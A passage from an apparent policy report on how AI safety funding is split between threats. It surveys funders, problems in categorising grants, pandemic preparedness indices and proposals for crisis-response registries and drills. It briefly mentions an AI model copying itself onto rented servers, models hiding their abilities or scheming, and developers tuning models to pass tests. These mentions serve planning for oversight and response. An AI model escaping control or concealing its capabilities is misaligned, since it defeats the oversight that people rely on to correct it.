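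In an earlier account of the research, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers estimated that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million in funding to change the content of their work by 30%. The targeted programmes he studied each offered only about $2–3 million in total. He also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and on subjects closer to the programmes' target subjects, but both effects faded after four to five years.

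Myers found that the extra cost of targeted funding may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants. His figures are for established biomedical researchers. Students who have not yet specialised should be much cheaper to direct, although a funder would have to wait for them to finish training.

It is risky for a whole field to concentrate on the most likely threat, because researchers will find it hard to switch subjects if the forecast changes. That difficulty also makes frequent changes of strategy expensive, so a funder who splits a budget should keep each team going long enough to learn its subject.

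### What carries over to AI safety

The Canadian grants paid for supplies, students and fieldwork, and recipients already held university posts. Many AI safety groups must pay their own salaries, so a grant that helps a professor might not pay for one full-time researcher at an independent institute. Grants are therefore more likely to have a minimum useful size in AI safety than in the fields that Fortin and Currie studied.

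Computing costs can raise the minimum further. If an experiment needs $500,000 of computing, five separate grants of $100,000 will not pay for it. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives shared equipment, such as telescopes and supercomputers, as a reason for concentrating money. But a funder can buy computing time centrally and share it among several small teams working on different threats.

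Access to models is different, because a team with enough money may still need a developer's permission. Access allowed the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack to challenge OpenAI's account of it, which a much larger team could not have done without access. The three researchers also relied on an AI model to read the records. Such help from AI may lower the critical mass for some kinds of work, if researchers can trust the model.

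How much dilution matters also depends on the kind of work. It makes sense to support many small teams with different approaches to aligning AI, because one very good idea could make up for many failures. Dilution is riskier in work on containing an AI system that has escaped human control, because a single missing capability could make the whole response fail, as the AI crisis pilot suggested.

The pilot is a small example of limited staff, since the researchers had time to rate only a fifth of the 65 capabilities. If they had spread the same effort over all 65, most would have received at most one rating.

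More money won't quickly remove such limits because, as MacAskill and Taylor pointed out, training people and starting projects takes time. Myers's results also suggest that even generous grants mostly attract people whose work is already close to the subject. A funder with more money than suitable researchers should probably spend some of it on training before starting teams to work on more threats.

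Counting one team per threat overstates the problem when a method works against several threats. A team that learns to detect when a model is hiding its abilities could help with tests for both hacking and biological weapons. In the twelve-researcher illustration, the teams on the two most likely threats avert 30 of the 100 points of harm. A third team of four, working on the 15% threat, averts another 7.5. If those four instead developed a method that averted 11% of the remaining harm, whichever threat arrived, they would avert slightly more (0.11 × 70 = 7.7).

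Shared methods also make it easier for researchers to change direction. A researcher who monitors AI agents for signs of hacking could probably move to monitoring them for signs of scheming without retraining from scratch, whereas a virologist would need years of training to do either. A funder worried about spreading money too thinly could therefore group threats by the skills needed to work on them and make sure each group has at least one full team.

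Threats without a team may still deserve one person's attention. If the institute in the illustration hired a thirteenth researcher, adding them to the team on the most likely threat would avert only one more point (0.025 × 40). The new researcher might do more good by keeping up with the three uncovered threats and the people who understand them, so that the institute could build a team quickly if one of those threats became more likely.

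## Where AI safety money and staff go

The institute in that illustration knew how many of its researchers worked on each threat, but nobody has equivalent figures for AI safety as a whole. Funders publish how much they give and often to whom, but most sort their grants by research method or type of recipient, so it is much harder to find out which threats the money is meant to address than who provides it.

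### The largest funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) profiles thirteen funders as of 1 November 2026. Manifund is itself a small funder, with a website where people post projects and donors choose among them. Many of its figures are best guesses from public information. These are the nine funders it expects to give most in 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety | Main focus |
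|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 75 | Technical research, governance, security, training |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 3 | Biology, cybersecurity, model safety, young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 18 | Advice to large donors |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 11 | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
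| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | 12 | Safety work in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 10 | Existential risk from AI |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million | 2 | Shared grant rounds for several donors |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | 1 | Urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 | Academic research |

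Adding up either column of money would count some of it more than once. For example, the research nonprofit FAR.AI received more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Fund. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Schmidt Sciences among the backers of the AI Safety Fund, a joint fund, along with four AI companies and Jaan Tallinn, who also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Adding up every organisation's announcements could therefore count the same Schmidt dollar when Schmidt gave it to the joint fund, again when the fund passed it on, and again when FAR.AI reported receiving it.

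Even the total for the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is uncertain. Its public database lists $324.3 million for its AI fund in 2025. Manifund reaches $409 million by adding a second fund, which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving has since reported $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). The $1 billion expected for 2026 is for catastrophic risks, so some of it may go to dangers other than AI.

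The database also leaves out some very large grants. One of them, $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, is two-thirds as large as everything the database lists for the AI fund so far in 2026. Another went to Redwood Research. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts that grant at $36 million, while Manifund reports more than $70 million over two years. These figures are compatible if Stan's covers a single year. Adding two or three missing grants could considerably change a breakdown of the published grants by threat.

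The thirteen funders are also less independent than they look. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he is among the first donors to Lightcone Commons. This gives one household a large influence over how the field divides its effort. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on twelve part-time recommenders, and Lightcone Commons has its own panel of evaluators. By giving through them, Moskovitz hedges against mistakes by Coefficient Giving's staff, though less against the chance that a view all these people share is wrong.

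Few people choose the grants. Manifund estimates that in 2026 Coefficient Giving will give about $13 million for each of its staff working on AI safety, and the OpenAI Foundation over $80 million, although the second figure counts only publicly named staff and the foundation is hiring. Someone responsible for that much money has little time to look into an obscure threat and will probably find it easier to make large grants to well-known organisations.

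### The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, gave away about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). This included $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for research at Berkeley on aligning superintelligent AI. A restructuring in October 2025 left the nonprofit with 26% of OpenAI, a stake then worth around $130 billion.

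The OpenAI Foundation now has two headline commitments, neither of which is a budget for AI safety. One is $25 billion for AI resilience and curing diseases, which the Foundation announced without a time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The other is at least $1 billion over a year, which Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, divides among life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes without saying how much each will get. The $1 billion includes the first spending from the $25 billion, so these two figures also overlap.

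Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the resilience programme. In June 2026 Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, named four areas for its first grants, which he chose because they combine "large, near-term risks and immediate impact":

- Bio-resilience aims to prevent engineered pandemics, detect outbreaks early, and improve protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medicines.
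- Cyber-resilience aims to protect critical systems, especially those of organisations that can't afford the best defences.
- AI model safety aims to keep models truthful, reliable and under human control.
- The fourth area is research into how AI affects young people's learning, relationships and development.

He compares AI with electricity, which at first caused fires and electrocutions in American cities. People made it safe with many separate protections, including insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing and building codes. He adds that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, but that he and his colleagues now see alignment as only one part of what is needed. In this report's terms, they have moved from a targeted strategy to a split one.

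Two of his four choices also depend on what others already fund. Large companies can secure their own computers, so he would fund security for companies that can't. AI companies already work on the safety of their models, so he would fund independent evaluators, public ways of checking that developers release models safely, and alignment research that anyone can use. His reasoning about neglectedness is sensible, but he gives no spending figures to support it.

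Zaremba uses "resilience" more broadly than most of the writers discussed earlier. The term includes keeping a model under control and keeping dangerous materials away from would-be attackers, both of which are prevention. It also includes the effect of AI on young people, which is serious but has little to do with the catastrophes that threat models describe. The programme's budget therefore covers more than coping with disasters that prevention failed to stop.

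The best-documented grant so far is $17.2 million to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that looks for signs of new diseases in wastewater and nasal swabs. Many detection systems check samples against a list of known pathogens, but an attacker could engineer a pathogen that isn't on the list. SecureBio instead sequences the genetic material in a sample without deciding beforehand what to look for. According to SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning*, the money should cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three, and extend nasal swab collection to three more cities.

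The SecureBio grant targets one class of threat but covers that class broadly, because the system it funds could detect a pathogen that nobody had described. The British government would have benefited from a similar system before Covid-19. The grant is also unusually easy to spend well. SecureBio's laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week but ran well below that because supplies were expensive, so money alone removes part of the problem.

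Outsiders can't yet tell how the rest of the programme divides among its four areas. In June Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. Manifund cites a late September report in Inside Philanthropy that the Foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes and approved more than $750 million. Approved money counts towards the $1 billion goal whether or not it has been paid out.

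More is known about the other programmes. In May, the Foundation set aside $250 million to study AI's effects on jobs, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026). OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced in October that another $50 million is going to 163 local nonprofits for community services, arts and journalism. The $130 million for resilience would be 13% of the $1 billion plan. Even if that share grows, most of the money will probably go to work few people would call AI safety.

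### Effort inside companies

AI companies sort risks by threat more often than funders do, because their safety rules depend on capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's three areas of consensus are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, which is the closest of the three to loss of control. Concentration of power is not among them. A company would find it awkward to set a threshold for that risk, since the threshold might measure the company's own lead over its rivals. Companies also change their lists. OpenAI, for example, stopped tracking persuasion in 2025.

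Such a list shows which risks staff are supposed to test for, but not how many people do the testing or what they spend. The sums may be large compared with outside grants. OpenAI's review of its agents' past behaviour cost more than $500,000 a day, as described earlier. At that rate, twenty days of review would cost as much as Schmidt Sciences gave to AI safety research in all of 2025. A breakdown of philanthropic grants alone could therefore be badly wrong about which threats receive the most attention.

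Companies also give away their own products, which makes comparison harder. In September 2026 OpenAI (the company, not the Foundation) committed $1 billion to help water utilities, electric grids, local governments, small banks and others find and repair flaws in their software. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026), the commitment is in credit for OpenAI's products, which the company hopes recipients will use within six months. If a dollar's worth of credit costs OpenAI 30 cents to provide, the commitment costs it $300 million. Its value to a small water utility depends on whether anyone there has time to make the repairs. Nvidia's promise of computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, is hard to compare with cash for the same reasons.

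A billion dollars of credit should not be counted as a billion dollars of grants, so these figures, which put defence against cyberattacks far ahead of the rest of AI safety, should not be taken at face value. Cyberdefence may still be well funded, since criminals already attack water systems and companies can sell products to the people defending them. After earlier attacks on American water systems, OpenAI had offered states and utilities no more than $1 million. Its billion-dollar offer came as AI companies were warning that such attacks would soon spread, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*.

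### Sorting grants by threat

Coefficient Giving's research calls illustrate why a breakdown by threat is difficult. In 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it invited proposals for technical research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months, according to *A Call for AI Safety Research*. Its applicant guide (Open Philanthropy, 2025) describes 21 research areas, with stars beside the funder's favourites and daggers beside topics for which it would set a high bar. The areas fall into five groups, which Granted AI, a website for grant seekers, describes as attacks on machine learning systems, misbehaviour by language models, methods for looking inside models, alternative ways of reducing risk, and theoretical work on aligning superintelligence.

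Most of these groups are methods, and one method can apply to more than one threat. A technique for looking inside a model might reveal a hidden goal, which matters for loss of control, or dangerous knowledge of viruses, which matters for biological attack. One of the starred areas, "Jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment", combines two threats. People usually jailbreak a model, or get round its safeguards, in order to misuse it, while an unintentionally misaligned model may do harm that nobody wants.

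Coefficient Giving's call for governance proposals has the same difficulty. Granted AI's list of its subjects includes technical governance, government policy, the policies of leading AI companies and international governance. These describe who would act and how, and a good law could help against almost any threat. Public research money follows a similar pattern. AI Forge, a programme run by two American government agencies, pays universities to study interpretability, control, robustness and assurance.

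An older LessWrong analysis sorted Open Philanthropy's 2024 technical grants in the same way. It counted about $28 million in total, with 68% for evaluations and benchmarks, but it does not show which dangers the evaluators were testing for.

Suppose a funder makes four grants: $10 million for testing whether AI models can help with hacking and biological weapons, $6 million for interpretability, $2 million for DNA screening and $2 million for repairing hospital software. If we count only the DNA screening grant as spending on biological threats, they get 10% of the $20 million. If we add half of the testing grant, they get 35%. If we add the whole testing grant, because the same staff and equipment serve both purposes, they get 60%.

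Which of these answers is best depends on how much of the testing work the two subjects share. The choice matters a lot to a funder who wants to support neglected work. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar looks six times as valuable when existing spending is estimated at $2 million instead of $12 million.

Biosecurity spending is also easy to undercount because funders categorise it differently. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* treats biosecurity as a separate field from AI and includes a $570,000 grant for SecureBio's early-warning project. The OpenAI Foundation pays for the same kind of work under a programme for AI resilience. Someone who searched only for AI grants would find the OpenAI Foundation's funding but miss Open Philanthropy's, and might conclude that hardly anyone had paid for early detection before 2026. Neither label is obviously correct, because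 detection is useful whether a pathogen comes from an AI-assisted attacker, an ordinary laboratory accident or nature.

### Targeting, hedging or convenience

Some of these budget choices are clearly deliberate. Open Philanthropy picked its 21 areas with technical advisers and ranked them. Zaremba names four areas and gives reasons for each. Jan Beckers, a German investor, has committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund whose subjects include loss of control, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and concentration of power. All three split their money, Open Philanthropy among methods and the other two mostly among threats.

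It is less clear that anyone is deliberately hedging against being wrong about the threats. Zaremba says he judges a risk by whether it is large and near and whether money can help soon. These are good criteria for choosing among known dangers, but an unidentified threat can't meet them because nobody knows how large or near it is. His plans for independent evaluators and detection that works on any pathogen would still provide some protection against such threats, though concern about named threats seems to motivate most of the funding for these generic measures.

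The large share for evaluations in 2024 fits two explanations equally well. A funder might choose evaluations as a hedge, since a good testing team can look for several dangers, or because a test produces a result the funder can check, which makes the grant easier to justify. To find out which reason mattered more, we would need to know whether the funder asked applicants to cover several threats, or whether most of the teams tested for the same one or two.

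There is better evidence that supply and circumstance shape where money and staff go. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call was partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding, according to *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*. How an open call's money is divided depends heavily on who applies and what they already know how to do, as Myers's results for medical research also suggest.

The organisers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round divided applications into a main track and two others called Freedom and Fairness. They expected to give $2–4 million through the Freedom track, but it received $31.2 million, almost half of the round and more than twice as much as the main track. The round's total was also more than double the organisers' highest estimate, partly because more money became available when Moskovitz joined. The recommenders may have had excellent reasons for each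 grant, but nobody could have predicted this split from the original plan, so the final proportions are poor evidence of a considered view about which threats matter most.

BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety and makes small grants, publishes a list of projects it would like somebody to start. As of November, all ten were in biosecurity, with AI safety projects still to come. This may be a coincidence of timing. Biosecurity projects may also be easier to describe concretely, since people know roughly what better masks or faster detection would involve but don't have a similarly clear idea of what would stop a scheming AI.

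The division of AI safety budgets seems to have developed from many separate decisions. Funders choose methods they believe in, applicants bring the skills they have, and companies give what they can supply cheaply. This produces some hedging across the field, but nobody is responsible for noticing what is missing. Among Manifund's thirteen profiles, Beckers's fund is the only one described as working on concentration of power, and it expects to give about $10 million a year across all its subjects. None of the profiles mentions a system for reporting AI incidents or a team to respond to them.

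Those gaps could come from how spending is labeled rather than from the spending itself. A grant for international governance may also help prevent a dictatorship, and governments may fund incident response from budgets that a list of philanthropists would not include. If the gaps are real, Ord's neglectedness argument suggests that a new funder should look there first.

The proportions could change quickly because much more money may be coming. Anthropic has promised a fund for the public good 5% of its shares, which were worth about $54 billion in late November, according to Cyprus Mail's *Musk pledges $18bn in SpaceX shares to US children* (2026). If the fund spent 1% of that on AI safety each year, it would give $540 million, more than Manifund records for Coefficient Giving in 2025. The company has not published detailed plans, and La Nación reports that the money might go to workers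 harmed by AI. If the company's share price fell, the fund would also lose value, so organisations that came to depend on it could lose income for reasons unrelated to the danger from AI.

Before that money arrives, existing funders could make the present division much easier to see by asking each applicant which threats the work would help against, and how much of its value would remain if the most likely of those threats turned out not to be real. Publishing the answers beside each grant would take very little work, and would let funders tell grants that hedge from grants that only have a general-sounding title, which nobody can do reliably from the current lists.

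## Measuring general resilience

Even if funders published which threats each grant addresses, outsiders would not learn whether the money achieved anything. This is a problem for generic spending because a team that prepares for any kind of AI crisis may wait years for one. If nobody can tell in the meantime whether the team would cope, its funder has no good basis for deciding whether to expand, reform or close it.

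Pandemic preparedness offers the best test of this objection, because researchers had scored almost every country's preparations just before Covid-19 arrived.

### How the Global Health Security Index works

The Global Health Security Index scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to handle disease outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, produces it with several partners and first published it in October 2019. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) lists its six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting and reporting them, responding quickly, treating patients, complying with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability, infrastructure and inequality. The categories contain 37 indicators, which scorers assess from public information. They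 might look for a national emergency plan, a laboratory that can test for priority diseases, or a record of exercises.

The overall score is a weighted average of the categories, so excellent laboratories can make up for a dysfunctional government in the score, though they may not in a real pandemic. In the 2021 edition, scores ranged from 16 to 75.9, and the United States ranked first.

### Preparedness scores and Covid-19 deaths

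*The Global Health Security Index and Joint External Evaluation score*, a study of deaths per million people in the first half of 2020, found a weak positive correlation (0.31) between index scores and deaths, so higher-scoring countries had, if anything, done worse. The correlation was 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary World Health Organization (WHO) assessment.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries much more carefully, covering the period up to September 2021. It used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) that correct for unreported infections and deaths. It adjusted infection rates for season, altitude, national income and other conditions, and adjusted the infection-fatality ratio (the share of infected people who die) for age, obesity and other risks. Neither preparedness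 index had a meaningful relationship with either outcome. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic scored poorly but had low adjusted rates of infection and death.

Trust had a clearer relationship with infections. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that the world would have had about 40% fewer infections if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust between people. The equivalent figure for trust in government is 13%. Both estimates depend on trust having caused the difference, which a comparison of countries can't establish. Trust had no clear relationship with the fatality ratio.

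A year later, Ledesma and colleagues reported the opposite result for preparedness. They calculated the ratio of each country's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 (deaths above the number expected in normal times) to the number of people who would have died if Covid-19 had killed each age group at the American rate. Across 183 countries, preparedness scores had almost no correlation with excess deaths before this adjustment for age (0.11) and a moderate negative correlation after it (−0.39). With income taken into account, a score five points higher on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average of 1.79.

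Failing to account for age and unreported deaths cannot fully explain the earlier studies' results, because Bollyky and colleagues adjusted for both. Their data also came from the same institute that Ledesma and colleagues used. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless attributes much of the puzzle to misclassified deaths and older populations, along with earlier epidemics.

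Two differences in method may explain more of the conflict. Bollyky and colleagues examined infections and the fatality ratio separately. If well-prepared countries had 10% fewer infections and a 10% lower fatality ratio, they would have 19% fewer deaths (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), and each 10% difference would be harder to detect than the combined one. They also removed the variation associated with national income before comparing the remainder with the index. Richer countries tend to score higher, so this step could have removed some of the effect of preparedness too. Ledesma and colleagues avoided this problem by including income and the score in one calculation. However, if richer countries are also more trusting, removing the income variation first should have weakened Bollyky and colleagues' result for trust as well, and that result survived.

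The positive finding also has a serious weakness. The relationship disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced IHME's estimates of excess deaths with those of the WHO or *The Economist*. For countries scoring below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues argue that the other two sources rely more on reported deaths, which can leave out most of the actual deaths, and cite a Zambian study that found ten times as many deaths as officials had reported. Their argument is reasonable, but most of the disputed countries lack good death records, so all three sources fill the gaps with statistical models. If a model predicts deaths partly from the quality of health care, which also raises a country's score, it may build some of the relationship into the data. Three of the study's eight authors worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

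Other studies show how much depends on when and where researchers look:

- Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the major EU countries and the UK. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with more deaths (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths (−0.55).
- *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found no relationship between the index and reported cases. After correcting for incomplete reporting, it found that a 10% higher score went with 13.5% fewer infections in the first 100 days.
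- A briefing from the New Zealand public health organisation PHCC reports that scores strongly predicted excess deaths in countries with land borders but had no meaningful relationship with them on islands.
- Boyce (2023), in *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, tested two indices of American states' preparedness against deaths in 2020. At first, better-prepared states reported more deaths. Later one index went with lower excess mortality, but most of the other comparisons showed nothing.

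Preparedness probably did reduce deaths somewhat, but the evidence is too fragile to justify a particular budget. A planner could also have called the index a failure in 2020 or a success in 2021 by choosing the outcome that suited her. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, discussed earlier, would measure resilience to AI in a similar way. Anyone who builds such an index should state beforehand which outcome it should predict, over what period, and what result would count as failure.

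The American result shows that a high average score can hide an important weakness. The United States had the highest score in the world, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the study had a lower death ratio. Ledesma and colleagues blame policies that varied between states, rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages from officials. The United States ranked only 30th among those countries for risk environment, the category most strongly linked to deaths and the only one linked to them in all three sources of data. Bollyky and colleagues found no such link, but both studies suggest that a health system's political and social surroundings mattered at least as much as its laboratories and plans.

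### Why success is hard to demonstrate

Resilience helps only when something goes wrong. Suppose a serious AI incident has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a good response team would halve the damage. The chance of ten years without an incident is about 82% (0.98¹⁰), and during that time an excellent team and a useless one could look the same. Covid-19 tested almost every country at once, but it was only one disease, so the results from 183 countries are much weaker evidence about the next pandemic than results from 183 separate disasters would be.

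Even after a disaster, it is hard to credit the outcome to one investment. Countries with good laboratories usually have good plans and communications too, so Ledesma and colleagues had to test their indicators one at a time, and the data can't show which of them saved lives. Sometimes there is no single correct way to divide the credit. If a testing laboratory and a team of contact tracers prevent 1,000 deaths together but none apart, all 1,000 people would have died if either had been missing. AI crises may often involve joint effects like this, as the AI crisis pilot suggested for loss of control.

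A country can also satisfy an indicator without having the capacity behind it. The index relies on what governments publish, and a plan is much easier to publish than to carry out. Britain's outdated influenza plan would still have earned credit. In the calculations that accounted for income, having a national emergency plan had no clear relationship with deaths. If money or prestige depends on the score, governments have a reason to write more documents. The index can underrate countries too, because they get no credit for capacity they never wrote about.

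### Diffuse benefits and concentrated costs

Poor measurement may be one reason that people spend too little on resilience. Another, according to *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, March 2026), is that the benefits are spread across society while a few organisations bear the costs. Suppose a shared crisis team costs $10 million a year and saves each of ten AI companies $3 million. Together they gain $20 million after covering the cost, but no company would pay for the team alone, and each would prefer the others to pay.

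AI companies also have reasons to keep their intentions vague. A company that publishes exactly what would make it stop a model loses room to negotiate with regulators and may fall behind its rivals. Uncertainty about what others will do makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which players stopped contributing enough to prevent a catastrophe when they didn't know where its threshold lay. He still thinks prevention comes first for existential risk, but he argues that the next dollar may do more good if spent on coordination, because companies' safety policies contain little about what happens after prevention fails.

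He proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write a library of possible AI crises. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans for these crises, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps.

Suppose an AI model copies itself onto rented servers. The developer's plan relies on the cloud provider to shut the servers down within an hour, but the provider plans to wait for a court order. Each plan looks sensible on its own, and only comparing them would reveal the conflict before a real escape. In the Medicare case, a registry might have revealed that OpenAI planned to send its warning to an inbox that nobody treated as urgent.

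Filing plans doesn't solve the measurement problem, because organisations may describe responses they have no ability or intention to carry out, which Mengesha warns would be "performative compliance". He would give good plans practical rewards, such as access to public computing resources, and make organisations post bonds that they lose if they fail to act when their own triggers are met. Bonds are the more promising idea, because they give organisations a financial reason to keep their promises. But they could also encourage companies to choose triggers so extreme or vague that nobody could prove they had been met, so the authority would need the power to reject bad triggers.

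A basic version needs only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a crisis. Governments could start one cheaply and see whether the filed plans work in the exercises.

### Checking capacity before a disaster

Funders can answer much of the accountability objection by checking whether a programme has the capacity it claims to have, even though they can't observe how many deaths it will prevent. People judge a fire brigade partly by whether its engines start and how quickly they arrive, which can be tested before a major fire.

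Response time is often the easiest part of resilience to check. SecureBio has promised to speed up its early-warning results, and this can be tested without a pandemic. A government could send its AI incident office a realistic warning, without telling the staff it was a drill, and time how long it took to reach someone with authority to act. Such a drill in Australia might have exposed the delays that later affected the Medicare warning.

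Response time has to be measured from when the problem arrives. The early study of the two preparedness indices also measured how long countries took to detect their first Covid-19 case, counting from 31 December 2019. Countries at higher risk of importing the virus from China tended to detect it sooner, presumably in part because it reached them sooner. In a drill, the organisers know exactly when the problem began, so they can tell a slow response from a late arrival.

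According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), Britain has held its largest national pandemic exercise, and its pandemic planning covers all five routes by which disease can spread. Ledesma and colleagues found no clear relationship between a country's score for exercises and its deaths, but their estimate was very imprecise. The number of exercises a country holds matters less than whether officials fix the problems the exercises reveal.

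Capability audits are broader. Mengesha and colleagues report that the UK's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment examined all 23 of the country's response capabilities and, for the first time, included red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for weaknesses. The Cabinet Office led the assessment with help from the Government Office for Science. Since the Cabinet Office also runs much of the resilience system, it was partly judging its own work. Outside scrutiny should help, and the minister Dan Jarvis said in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *UK Resilience Academy* (2026) that the Cabinet Office had developed a programme in which independent experts examine plans for the most serious national risks.

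Auditors still have to look beyond the plans, because they learn more by switching on emergency generators than by reading a plan for them. An official told a UK parliamentary committee that the government was introducing peer review for the local partnerships that prepare for emergencies, and described its existing checks on local capabilities as being done "from a planning perspective".

The audit also has a gap on AI. Mengesha and colleagues write that the UK's risk register treats AI as a long-term trend instead of a possible sudden emergency, so the capabilities assessment is the only current way to prepare for an acute AI crisis. The assessment lacks a set of AI scenarios, and no department is clearly responsible for working out what such scenarios would require. Hospitals and command centres could therefore pass the audit without anyone checking whether the government could get a dangerous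 model shut down.

### The same standard for targeted work

Targeted work often produces a number, which makes it look easier to measure, but the number may not show how much risk the work averted. Suppose a laboratory finds that its model gives useful help on 80% of test questions about biological weapons, then adds a filter that cuts the figure to 10%. If the original chance of a successful attack with the model's help was 0.8%, and the chance is proportional to the help available, the filter cuts it to 0.1%. If the attacker can get the same help from an open-weight model, the chance stays at about 0.8%, even though the test results are the same.

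The other difficulties apply here too. A year without a biological attack doesn't show that the filter worked, and if somebody does foil an attack, DNA screening and the police may have contributed along with the filter. Developers can adjust a model until it passes a particular test without making it much safer elsewhere. Mengesha cites research finding that even sophisticated tests of AI hacking ability fail to capture real-world risk. Evaluations dominated Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants in 2024, so this problem affects much of the field's most measurable work.

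It is more sensible to judge both incident-response teams and capability testing by demonstrated capacity than by how many disasters they prevent. Nobody can count the disasters a response team prevents, but a funder who rejects the team for that reason should also reject most capability testing. An auditor can send the team a false alarm and time the reply, just as she can order dangerous DNA sequences under a false name and count how many suppliers refuse.

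Targeted work is easier to test. An auditor checking DNA synthesis screening knows which sequences to order, but nobody can write a drill for a pathway that no one has imagined. The closest substitute is a drill that is new to the people taking part. Outsiders could write several scenarios, including some unlike anything the team has practised, and keep them secret until the day. A team that contains a familiar kind of cyberattack in four hours and an unfamiliar AI failure in six probably has fairly general capacity. If the unfamiliar failure takes three days, the funder has paid for a targeted defence that was described as a general one.
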